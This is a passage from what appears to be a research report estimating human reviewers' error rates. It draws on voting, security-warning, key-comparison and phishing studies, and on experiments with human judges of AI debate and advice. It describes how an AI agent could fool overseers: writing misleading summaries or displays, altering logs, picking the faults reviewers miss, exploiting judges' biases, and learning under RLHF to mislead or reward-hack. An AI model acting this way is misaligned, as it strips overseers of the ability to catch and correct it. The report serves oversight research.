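Telling people that the paper was the official record got nearly everyone to look at it, but only 16% reported the error. Those who looked because of this prompt were about as likely to report it as those who looked unprompted, and the rate was low in both groups. An AI company that required reviewers to open every request before approving it could get the same result, with almost perfect compliance in its logs and most of the faults still missed.

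The slate made the biggest difference, at least for people who followed it. Of the 26 participants who voted exactly as it directed, 19 (73%) noticed the error, compared with one of the eight who did not. These groups are small, and the slates were random, so participants may have been checking that they followed instructions about unfamiliar names. Bernhard and colleagues did not test lists that voters wrote themselves. Their participants were also better educated than the average US voter.

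The low figure from this experiment, 7%, is easy to misuse because it counts only the people who reported an error without being prompted to check. About six times as many looked at their ballots. *An Internet Voting System Fatally Flawed in Creative New Ways* (2024), a security analysis of a voting protocol called MERGE, incorrectly gives 7% as the measured share of voters who "follow instructions" to verify a printed ballot.

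### Why the two studies disagree

In Houston, 76% of the 25 people who looked found a change, while in Ann Arbor only 17% of the 36 people in the unprompted group reported one. The samples are small, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference because the 95% confidence intervals, roughly 57–89% and 8–32%, don't overlap.

The written list probably explains much of the gap. Everyone in Houston had one and kept it throughout, while the unprompted voters in Ann Arbor chose their own candidates and had to remember them. When Bernhard and colleagues did hand out slates, 33 people looked and the group made 23 reports, or 70%, close to the Houston figure.

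The faults were also easier to find in Houston, where some participants had 40% of their choices changed (sixteen on the long ballot) and had to spot only one. In Ann Arbor, only one choice was changed, often in an obscure contest. When the change was in one of the five most prominent contests, 14% of unprompted voters identified it in the survey.

"Looking" also meant different things in Houston and Ann Arbor. Nearly all the Houston participants who looked had just been told to check, whereas in Ann Arbor even a two-second glance counted. The Ann Arbor participants who noticed the error took an average of 121 seconds between printing the ballot and submitting it, compared with 43 seconds for the others. Some people may also have seen the error and said nothing. In the survey, five of those who mentioned a discrepancy thought they might have caused it. This can't explain much of the gap,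 though, because only slightly more people reported the error in the survey than to poll workers.

A later experiment tested how well people do when checking is their only task. Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, told 64 people to find every difference between the printout and their votes, and let them keep their slates. Across 1,440 contests, participants missed three changes and raised one false alarm, for an accuracy of 99.8%. Accuracy slightly overstates their performance, because most contests were unchanged and someone who flagged nothing would have scored about 84%. But if the experimenters divided participants evenly among the conditions, there were 224 changes, and people found almost 99% of them.

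This is strong evidence that ordinary people can compare two lists accurately. Careful comparison took participants an average of 57 seconds for five contests and 226 seconds for forty, or about 11 and 6 seconds per contest. A company that wants this accuracy from reviewers has to give them enough time and a written record of what the correct output should contain. Many AI outputs have no such record, and people reviewing them are more like the Ann Arbor voters who relied on memory.

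### Glances in real polling places

Kortum and colleagues expected real voters to look more often than their 2020 participants, because a real vote matters to the person casting it. Observations at polling places support this, if a brief glance counts. DeMillo, Kadel and Marks watched 87 voters in Gatlinburg, Tennessee, during a 2018 primary election. According to Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand*, 53% looked at the printout, for an average of 3.9 seconds, or about a fifth of a second for each of the 18 contests on the ballot.

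A much larger study in Georgia found similar behaviour. Observers timed more than 4,000 voters in 39 precincts on Election Day in 2020, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution obtained the results through a public records request. Twenty per cent of voters didn't check the printout at all, 31% looked for less than a second, 30% for one to five seconds, and 19% for longer. The rate of "looking" is therefore 80%, 49% or 19%, depending on whether the threshold is any glance, one second or five seconds. Even five seconds is far less than the careful checkers needed, which was nearly a minute for five contests.

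People report checking much more often than observers see them do it. CEIR's *Confidence in Georgia 2020 21 Elections* describes a survey in which 90% of voters who had used the new machines said they had double-checked the printout. The difference in samples is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the survey and the observations. Someone who glanced at the paper may sincerely remember having checked it. A company estimating how often its reviewers check should measure the time they spend with each item on screen rather than rely on a questionnaire.

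DeMillo and colleagues also tested memory by showing departing voters at another Tennessee polling place a blank ballot and asking whether it was the one they had just used. When the ballot listed the wrong candidates for one office, 56% said it was theirs. A commenter on the Princeton post objected that the researchers hadn't recorded how long people studied the ballot or how much time had passed since they voted. This makes the result weak evidence, though it fits the idea that people without a list check against an unreliable memory.

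Many voters also don't know that there is anything to check. *How Voters Review and Verify Ballots* (Chapman, Baumeister and colleagues, 2024) found no strong habit of verifying printouts. The Center for Civic Design's summary of the research reports that most participants trusted the device as they would a home printer, and fewer than half realised that the paper was the vote that counted. Instructions to review the choices on screen made matters worse, because they suggested that the checking was over once the ballot printed. An engineer who has already read an AI agent's plan may likewise assume that the final command doesn't need checking.

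### Browser warnings

Web browsers supply far more data, though on a slightly different task. When a browser can't confirm a website's identity from its certificate, or flags the site for possible fraud or malware, it shows a warning, and the user either turns back or clicks through. Researchers usually report the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users override. This rate doesn't distinguish users who never read the warning from those who read it and decide it is a false alarm, because both click through.

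*The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) reports an early laboratory study in which 67 customers of one bank did routine tasks on its website while the researchers gradually removed signs of security. Nobody withheld a password after the browser stopped showing that the connection was encrypted. The researchers then removed the picture each customer had chosen to help them recognise the real site, and 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts still entered their passwords. Safeguards like these depend on people noticing that something is missing, with nothing on the screen to prompt them.

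Warnings that interrupt people also did badly in the laboratory. *Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009) tested certificate warnings from several browsers. Between 55% and 100% of participants ignored them, depending on the browser, according to Computerwoche's *Security certificate warnings don't work, researchers say*. Two warnings that the researchers designed did better, but too many people still clicked through them. The researchers recommended blocking dangerous connections outright where possible.

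People behaved better in the field. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used data that Firefox and Chrome had collected on more than 25 million warnings. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For certificate warnings, they clicked through about a third of Firefox's and 70% of Chrome's. Akhawe and Felt concluded that warnings can work and that designers shouldn't give up on them.

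The experiments themselves may explain part of the difference. In the study by Schechter and colleagues, participants who played an invented customer behaved significantly less securely than those who risked their own passwords. Participants may also assume that a university wouldn't expose them to real harm. For the same reasons, trials with people judging AI could underestimate how careful they are. But browsers had also changed their warnings by 2013, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the laboratory setting.

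In field data, nobody knows how many of the overridden warnings were real. Certificate warnings often come from harmless but badly configured sites, and a user who clicks through such a warning has made no mistake. A click-through rate of a third therefore doesn't mean a third of attacks succeed.

Design can change how often people heed a warning without changing what they understand. Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning so that a prominent button led back to safety and the option to continue was harder to find. The share of users who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points, but most still didn't understand the threat. An approval screen could similarly steer engineers towards "reject". Fewer harmful commands would get through, but if the engineers understood the commands no better than before, they would also reject more good ones, which would improve soundness but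 reduce completeness.

Reeder and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they responded to real warnings. People gave many reasons for continuing past them, which varied with the situation, and no single failure explained most of the decisions. Further gains would have to come from correcting many small misunderstandings.

### Habituation

People respond less to something the more often they see it, an effect psychologists call habituation. Anderson, Vance and colleagues observed it directly in a 2015 experiment by scanning people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and fell further with each repetition. The drop was much smaller for warnings that changed their appearance each time.

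The same group later ran longer studies. Brain scans and eye tracking showed that people's attention to warnings declined over a five-day working week, with a partial recovery between days. In a three-week field experiment, people installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about risky permissions. They heeded fewer of these warnings as the weeks passed, but the decline was much smaller among people whose warnings kept changing appearance.

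Reeder and colleagues did not find habituation to be the main problem with modern browser warnings. This is compatible with the scanner results if most people rarely see such warnings. A reviewer who approves an AI agent's commands all day is more like the people in the scanner. How often she checks in the first week may be a poor guide to how often she checks in the tenth, particularly if almost every request so far has been harmless. People also tend to miss faults because they are rare. Changing the look of the approval screen should slow the decline in checking, but the reviewer may notice the new layout and still not read the command.

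### When not checking is rational

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that ignoring security advice is often a sensible economic decision. Following the advice protects people from the direct cost of an attack, but it takes time, which those who give the advice tend to treat as free. Herley calculated that if US users spent one minute a day inspecting web addresses to avoid phishing, the time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all phishing losses. He also argued that virtually every certificate warning users saw was a false alarm, so heeding the warnings took effort and gained them almost nothing.

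The argument relies on average losses, so it weakens when one missed fault can do enormous damage. Even then, it can explain why a particular reviewer doesn't check. Suppose a check takes 30 seconds of an engineer's time, worth 50p, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. If approving a harmful request costs the company £100,000, each careful check saves it £10 on average. But if the only consequence for the engineer is a bad day that she would pay £300 to avoid, the check is worth only 3p to her. She has good reason to skip it, especially if her manager counts how many requests she clears. Training her to recognise harmful commands won't change that calculation, but giving her paid time to check might.

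### Rates by task, setting and instruction

Someone estimating the rate for a new system should start from the row below that best matches the reviewer's task and prompting, and adjust for the number of requests and the time available. "Heeded" means the user turned back at the warning.

| Task | Setting | Instruction or prompt | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a printed ballot, slate in hand | Mock election | None | 2% looked | Kortum and colleagues, 2020 |
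| Same | Same | Reminders before voting and after printing | 44% looked | Kortum and colleagues, 2020 |
| Find every change, slate in hand | Laboratory | Told that this was the job | About 99% of changes found | Kortum and colleagues, 2022 |
| Check a printed ballot from memory | Mock polling place | None | 40% looked, 6.6% reported the error | Bernhard and colleagues |
| Check a printed ballot, slate in hand | Mock polling place | Asked after printing about each selection | 95% looked, 86% reported the error | Bernhard and colleagues |
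| Check a printed ballot | Real election, Tennessee | Nothing added by researchers | 53% looked, for 3.9 seconds on average | DeMillo and colleagues, via Princeton CITP |
| Check a printed ballot | Real election, Georgia | Nothing added by researchers | 49% looked for at least a second, 19% for more than five | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| Notice that a bank's security picture is missing | Laboratory, own account | None during the study | 8% withheld their password | Schechter and colleagues |
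| Respond to a certificate warning | Laboratory | The warning itself | 0–45% heeded, depending on browser | Sunshine and colleagues, via Computerwoche |
| Respond to a certificate warning | Field, Firefox | The warning itself | About 67% heeded | Akhawe and Felt |
| Respond to a malware or phishing warning | Field, Chrome and Firefox | The warning itself | About 75% (Chrome) and 90% (Firefox) heeded | Akhawe and Felt |

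## Estimating how often people who check are right when someone is trying to fool them

People who compare two lists with enough time and no other task find almost every difference. The 64 careful ballot checkers caught about 99% of the changes, but nobody in that experiment was trying to fool them. An attacker will choose a change that people tend to miss.

### Accidental and chosen faults

Suppose a reviewer misses 2% of ordinary errors in an AI agent's commands, but 40% of errors involving a wildcard, a symbol that makes a deletion cover more files than it seems to. If one accidental error in a hundred involves a wildcard, a test on accidental errors will give a miss rate of 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 2.4%. A hostile agent would always use wildcards and succeed 40% of the time.

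More generally, let m(f) be the chance that the judge misses fault f, and D(f) the share of accidental faults that are of type f. Then

miss rate for accidents = Σ D(f) m(f)

miss rate under attack = max m(f), over the faults the attacker can produce.

Checkers' error rate on accidental faults is an average over those faults. An attacker who can produce any of them can choose the one checkers miss most often, so the average is at best a lower limit on the error rate under attack. A bigger test estimates the average more precisely, but it may not contain a single example of the worst fault.

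### Codes that almost match

Experiments on comparing encryption keys have measured this gap directly. Messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal let users compare a longer version of Ana and Ben's code, called a fingerprint. When someone intercepts the messages, the two fingerprints normally differ almost everywhere, but an attacker with enough computing power can produce one that nearly matches.

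Shirvanian, Saxena and George (2017), in *On the Pitfalls of End-to-End Encrypted Communications*, tested 25 university students with codes that were entirely wrong and codes that were only partly wrong. They warned the students about the risk and asked them to be diligent. An examiner in another room sent each student a code by text message, and the student switched between apps to compare it with the one in WhatsApp. Students accepted the code 7% of the time when all of it was wrong, 52% when one block of digits was wrong, and 60% when a single digit was wrong.

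The overall rate was about 40% because the researchers used equal numbers of the three fakes. If they had used only codes that were wrong throughout, they would have reported 7%. Each percentage rests on roughly 25 judgements, so none is precise, but the gap between 7% and 60% is too large to explain by chance. The students also rejected 23% of the codes that did match, so their errors reduced completeness as well as soundness.

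The same students did far better when they sat next to the examiner with the two phones side by side. They accepted under 3% of the wrong codes and rejected none of the right ones. Shirvanian and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra mental effort of comparing codes across two apps on one phone. An engineer who has her task in one window and the agent's command in another has the same problem, which is easy to fix.

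But people can miss differences even when codes are displayed side by side. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (2023) reports an experiment in which 162 paid online participants compared pairs of codes on two simulated phone screens. The near-matching pairs differed in only one group of five digits, just past the middle, where people tend to pay less attention. Participants accepted 13.2% of these fakes when the codes had 20 digits, 30.9% at 40 digits and 43.5% at 60, the length that WhatsApp and Signal use.

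The timings suggest this is because people stop at the first difference they see. They typically took about three seconds to judge a pair of codes that differed throughout, however long the codes were. With 60-digit codes, they took about nine seconds to judge a near-match and eleven to judge an identical pair. Rejecting a careless fake therefore takes hardly any checking, but catching a good one requires reading to the middle of the code with full attention.

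Length may not be the whole explanation, because the longer fakes were also closer copies. Eleven of twelve groups of digits matched in the 60-digit codes, but only three of four in the 20-digit ones. Producing the longer fakes also takes roughly 10²⁵ computations rather than 10⁵, even before the apps' own measures to slow attackers down. A longer code therefore stops attackers who lack that much computing power, but leaves users worse at spotting fakes from those who have it.

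The errors were concentrated in certain people. Each participant saw four near-matching fakes. Of the 54 people in the 60-digit group, 17 accepted all four and 21 rejected all four. If each person had independently had a 43.5% chance of error on each fake, only about two would have accepted all four, and five or six would have rejected them all. Those 17 made 68 of the group's 94 errors. Asking one of them to check again would probably achieve little, while asking somebody else might help a lot. An attacker who can choose the reviewer as well as the fault will succeed more often than either average suggests.

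### Words, digits and the frequency of attacks

How a code is written also affects how well people compare it. Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*, showed 1,047 online participants a code on a business card next to a code on a phone. They tested six formats, keeping the amount of information the same and assuming an equally strong attacker for each. Participants missed 10.4% of near-matching fakes (50 of 479) in hexadecimal, the mix of digits and letters that many security tools use. They missed 6.3% (59 of 931) in plain digits and 3.0% (28 of 936) in generated sentences, such as "That lazy snow agrees upon our tall offer."

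An approval screen could apply this by describing a command's effect in words. That is safe only if trusted software writes the description, because an agent that wrote it could describe a harmful command as harmless.

These miss rates are probably lower than those in real use. In trial runs, Dechand and colleagues found that people who met frequent attacks caught far more of them. In the main experiment, one in ten counted comparisons was a near-matching fake, and participants knew they were supposed to spot mismatches. Someone who approves an honest agent's commands may go months before meeting a first attack.

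In 2017, Tan, Bauer and colleagues ran an experiment with 661 people under conditions they describe as realistic. According to the abstract in CPS-VO's security research bibliography, *Biblio*, a simulated attack succeeded against 6% of people with the best format and 72% with the worst. People missed 35% of attacks with 48-digit numeric codes, compared with the 6.3% that Dechand and colleagues found for 34 digits. *The Effect of Length* suggests that Dechand's participants may have been unusually attentive, because they also took longer. A designer who relied on just one of these studies to estimate a judge's error rate could be wrong by a factor of five.

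### Finding and completing the check

All of these experiments showed people the two codes, but real users first have to find them. *Performance and Usability of Visual and Verbal Fingerprints* (2021) describes an earlier study by Schröder and colleagues in which 21 of 28 computer science students couldn't verify their contact's key in Signal.

Instructions make a large difference. *Is that you, Alice?* (Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reports a study in which 36 pairs of people used WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger for tasks such as sending a credit card number. The researchers told the first 12 pairs only about possible threats, and told the other 24 that comparing keys was important too. The average success rate was 14% in the first group and 79% in the second.

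Even with the fuller instructions, finding and completing the check took about 11 minutes. *Action Needed! Helping Users Find and Complete the Authentication Ceremony in Signal* (Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of Signal with added prompts and a simpler check, tested on 30 pairs. This and later redesigns helped people understand the check and carry it out correctly. Poor results in the original apps were therefore partly the designers' fault, and a company shouldn't conclude that its reviewers are incapable before trying a better interface.

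### Codes read aloud

In *On the Security and Usability of Crypto Phones*, Shirvanian and Saxena (2015) tested the part of Ana and Ben's protocol that people carry out. They had 128 online participants call an automated system, listen to a minute of someone's speech, and then hear codes read aloud. Participants were supposed to accept a code only if the words matched those on the screen and the voice was the one they had heard earlier.

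Half of the participants compared two-word codes, which carry as much information as Ana and Ben's four digits. In theory, an attacker has a 0.0015% chance of getting two such codes to match by luck. But participants also accepted 26% of codes in which both words were wrong. The attacker's total chance of success is therefore about 26%, almost all of it from human error.

The other half compared four-word codes, which in theory are 65,536 times harder to beat. They accepted 32% of codes with every word wrong and 52% of codes with one word wrong. The extra words reduced the already negligible risk of an attacker matching the code by chance, but increased the more important risk of people accepting a wrong code.

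Participants turned down 22–25% of the genuine codes, so they weren't accepting everything. They also had little reason to relax, because three-quarters of the calls were attacks of some kind. When the words were right but software was imitating the voice, they accepted 39–44%. A friend's voice might be harder to fake than one heard for a minute, but imitation software has improved greatly since 2015.

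The table compares fakes that were wrong throughout with fakes that were nearly right. Two studies used the obvious fakes to screen out inattentive participants, so the ranges in those rows are estimates based on how many people failed the screening.

| Comparison | People | Accepted when wrong throughout | Accepted when nearly right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 digits, switching between apps | 25 | 7% | 60% | Shirvanian and colleagues |
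| 48 digits, read aloud | 25 | 13% | 37% | Shirvanian and colleagues |
| Two words, read aloud | 64 | 26% | 29–30% | Shirvanian and Saxena |
| Four words, read aloud | 64 | 32% | 52% | Shirvanian and Saxena |
| 60 digits, side by side | 54 | 3–12% (all lengths) | 44% | *The Effect of Length* |
| Written codes, six formats | 1,047 | 2–4% | 3–10% | Dechand and colleagues |

### Phishing and the limits of training

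Phishing messages imitate a trusted sender to get people to click a link or give up a password. Phishing is closer than code comparison to what judges of AI face, because the reader has to decide whether to believe a plausible message written by an attacker. In a code comparison, anyone who looks hard enough can see the right answer. Companies have trained employees to recognise phishing for years, so there is good evidence on how much training helps.

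In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. They ran ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months and showed training material to employees who fell for one, except those in a control group. The trained employees' average failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Having recently taken the annual security course made no significant difference to failure rates.

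The choice of message affected click rates far more than training did. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update their email password, but about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. Switching from the first message to the second would gain an attacker 29 percentage points, about seventeen times the reduction from training. A company that had tested its staff only with the password message would have concluded that almost none of them could be fooled.

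Repeated attempts also fooled more people. By the end of the eight months, more than half of the employees had clicked on at least one bad link. Mira's agent has the same advantage because it can propose a harmful command again after each rejection.

One reason is that few people studied the material. Three-quarters of the visits to the training pages lasted a minute or less. Employees who completed an interactive version did better afterwards, but people who finish a course voluntarily may have been more careful to begin with. The trial is therefore strong evidence against training as companies usually deliver it, but weaker evidence about training that people complete.

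Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) had already reached a similar conclusion in *Phishing in Organizations*, a 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees at one company. About a third of the employees clicked on at least one simulated phishing link or attachment. Those who received training after failing a test did no better later, and in some respects did worse. The training page may have given them a false sense of security by suggesting that the company was protecting them. Warnings attached to suspicious emails did help.

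High scores on a test may not carry over to real life either. Canfield and colleagues (2017) gave a phishing-detection test to people who had agreed to let researchers monitor their home computers. The scores were unrelated to whether their computers had malware or malicious files, or had visited malicious addresses. Those outcomes depend on many things besides skill, including which attacks a person encounters, so the result doesn't show that skill is useless. But it means that passing a test on spotting manipulative debate arguments would be poor evidence of how well a judge would handle real ones.

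Training teaches people the signs of past attacks, and an attacker can leave those signs out. Some login methods avoid the problem by not asking the person to recognise a fake site, but a system that needs the person's judgement can't do this.

### When the display is false

In every case so far, the person had evidence of the attack in front of them. But in February 2025, several people at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved a transaction when the screen they relied on showed no evidence of the attack. The exchange lost about $1.5 billion in the largest cryptocurrency theft up to that time.

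Bybit kept a large reserve of the currency ether in a wallet that required several authorised people to sign before funds could be moved. On 21 February, the signers used a web interface from an outside supplier, Safe, to approve what they thought was a routine transfer to another of the company's wallets. Attackers, whom the FBI identified as North Korean, had compromised the supplier and changed what the interface did for Bybit. Ben Zhou, the chief executive and one of the signers, said that everyone saw the correct destination and the correct web address. But the transaction they signed changed the code that controlled the wallet and gave the attackers control of the wallet.

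These signers were right to approve the transfer on the screen, because it matched what they had set out to do. Their error was therefore different in kind from that of the participants who accepted a wrong code. In the notation of the guarantees, a judge answers H(d(x)), where x is the real transaction, d is the display and H is the human oracle. A proof that uses H(x) implicitly assumes that d(x) = x. If the display is false, even a perfect judge of what is on the screen gives the wrong answer about x.

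More signers protect against mistakes in H, but not against a false d. Suppose each signer independently misses a harmful transaction 10% of the time, and the attacker has a 1% chance, q, of controlling the display they share. If a false display fools everyone, the chance that n signers all approve is

q + (1 − q) × 0.1ⁿ.

The risk of a successful attack is 10.9% with one signer, about 1.1% with three, and 1.0% with ten. Adding more signers can't lower it further. If the attacker already controls the display, q is 1 and the attack always succeeds. Requiring several signatures can also make a company feel safe enough to neglect the display.

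Even without a false display, an extra person helps only if the attacker has to fool everyone. In a two-person conversation, fooling either person may be enough to expose some messages. Shirvanian and colleagues calculate that if each user accepts a fake code 40% of the time, the attacker fools at least one of them 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time.

A second, independent display of the transaction would have given the signers a chance to notice the deception. In principle they had one, because they confirmed the transaction on separate hardware devices. But the devices didn't show it in a form the signers could readily interpret, so the web page remained the only description they could understand. A second display has to be readable as well as independent. Three signers who each decode the transaction with different software have three chances to notice a discrepancy that ten signers reading the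 same web page would all miss.

When the attacker is an AI agent, it may also write the display that reviewers rely on. If they approve code changes based on the agent's own summary, one misleading summary deceives all of them, however carefully they read it. The same is true if the agent can alter the software that logs its actions, one of the concerns raised by reviewers of DeepMind's safety case. Debate offers some protection, because an honest opponent can object that a quotation leaves out a crucial line. But the judge will see that objection only if neither the dishonest debater nor anyone working with it controls the display.

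## Estimating the error rate of people who judge AI, and whether the security record applies to them

The evidence so far has come from voters, messaging-app users and office workers, as proxies for the people who judge AI. Researchers have also tested such judges directly by asking people to decide debates, weigh an AI system's advice, approve an agent's actions or review its code.

### Debate experiments up to 2024

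In the first results with human judges, from 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions more accurately. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges then did better with debate than with consultancy, in which one expert argues for a single answer that may be wrong. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges in this set-up, and that optimising the debaters to persuade made judges more accurate. A stronger consultant made judges less accurate, because they agreed with it more often whether or not it was right.

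The hidden text probably explains part of the gain. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage weakened when judges could read the passage themselves. The debaters may have been supplying missing quotations more than helping judges reason. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested model judges with no information hidden from them, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. This situation is harder for a guarantee to cover, because people who judge advanced AI may have all the evidence and still be unable to evaluate it.

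Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people approve of, so a model can earn reward by becoming more convincing without becoming more accurate. Wen and colleagues raised this problem in *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* (2024). *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes similar behaviour towards a model judge. A system trained without an opponent learned tricks such as impersonation and announcing that the judge was convinced. Training with an opponent reduced this kind of cheating.

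### Two experiments with human judges in 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people in five set-ups. The study used ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges started with a true general belief about their topic and half with a false one. Each judge chose between two specific statements, read a debate about them and chose again. The debaters were two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, which each took three turns of up to 100 words.

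With debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Judges who dropped their prior beliefs and guessed would have scored 50% on average, so more than half of the gain from debate could come from people giving up false beliefs rather than finding the truth. The percentages imply about 92 judges, and with so few, even 57.6% is within the range that guessing could produce.

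Voting by groups of judges gave the best results. When Carro and colleagues weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. A simple vote reached 62.5%. These figures come from a reanalysis of the same judgements, in which individuals averaged 61.3% after the debate, so voting added between one and four points. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before judges talked to each other and 62.2% afterwards. Confidence was more informative, as judges who rated theirs at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though they made only 28% of the judgements.

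The proofs depend on debaters narrowing their dispute to something the judge can check, as Alice and Bob did when their dispute about prime numbers ended on one number that the judge could test. The debates in this experiment stayed on the original claim, so the judge had to decide which side sounded right. The result is a reasonable estimate of how well non-experts judge a short argument outside their field. It may underestimate how well they would settle a narrow factual dispute, such as which version of a library a program uses.

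In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate between two AI systems about who was guilty in a short detective story. In most of the debates, one side argued in a style that exploited a known bias, such as the tendency to trust longer answers. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

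The four styles together moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If a plain debate would have split the judges evenly, the biased side would win over about 59% of them. The estimates for the separate styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own. Only 30% of participants could say which side was biased. They picked that side 48% of the time, while everyone else picked it 63% of the time.

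A real adversary could do better or worse than this. Liu and colleagues kept a debate only if its style had swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way, so an unselected debate might have a smaller effect. But nobody trained the debaters against people, and a system that learns from thousands of human verdicts could find styles that work better than the four the researchers took from the literature.

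Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, an average only slightly better than chance. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because each of the experiment's four stories had a fixed order, so the comparison is between two stories and two others. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This might mean that judges should look for such evidence, or only that some debates contained more of it.

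### Advice from a system that is usually right

Judges who know that a system is usually right have good reason to agree with it, but they have often missed its errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban. Participants could question the model GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. They knew that it was usually but not always right, and it was right about three of each person's four questions.

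The judges' final answers were 71% accurate, but they would have scored 75% by accepting every answer the model gave. On the questions the model initially got wrong, they found the right answer 72 times out of 192, or 37.5%, which is worse than guessing. Even this overstates their skill, because in 20 of those 72 cases the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. Offering a £6 bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

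Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not improve their accuracy overall, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that an opposing argument helps most when the model is wrong. In another experiment, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were false.

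Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a hopeful 2022 result from Bowman and colleagues, who found that people working with a model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, participants who sent the model more than one message were less likely to be right than those who sent one or none. Successful participants may simply have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, so it offers less protection as models improve. In the published version, Recchia and colleagues (2026) caution that their own negative results apply to simple methods and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

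Newer models and tasks closer to real oversight produced the same pattern. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people judge 3,957 items, including possible deception by a model and plans that might be unsafe. Three people judged each item, and their most common answer became the panel's answer. The researchers compared unaided panels with panels helped by one of two models. Claude Sonnet offered three candidate answers with reasons, while Gemini split the task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about.

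| Help given to the panel | Right on all items | Right on items the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| None, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

When models helped, overall accuracy barely changed, but people made over a third fewer of the corrections they were there to make. A company that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the help was harmless. Shi and colleagues describe the comparison as observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. They also chose tasks that models often get wrong, so overall accuracy was lower than it would be on routine work.

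People can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but they need to find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. Some had an assistant that always argued for the right answer at first, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, the inaccurate assistant persuaded participants 48% of the time, and the accurate one 38%.

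Jones and colleagues also found little sign that true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. Truth helped only when participants were already very confident in their answer. This matters for debate, which depends on lies being harder to defend than the truth, although the assistants in this study faced no opponent. Someone who approves an agent's work is usually in the no-feedback condition, because a harmful action she missed looks just like a harmless one until the damage appears.

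### How persuasive AI systems are

AI systems can now persuade people in text better than the best human persuaders can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In one, the persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had weeks to prepare. The debaters moved people's views on British policy questions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved views 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

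The advantage seems to come from the volume of information. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had similar results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises them as showing that factual richness mattered more than model size or tailoring the message to the person. A system therefore doesn't need to know much about a particular judge to sway her.

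These results measure changes in political opinion, where there is often no right answer, so they don't give an error rate. They also apply more to approval than to debate. An engineer who approves an agent's command reads only the agent's own explanation of it, whereas a debate has two AI systems of similar skill, and making both more persuasive need not favour the dishonest one.

### People who approve an agent's actions

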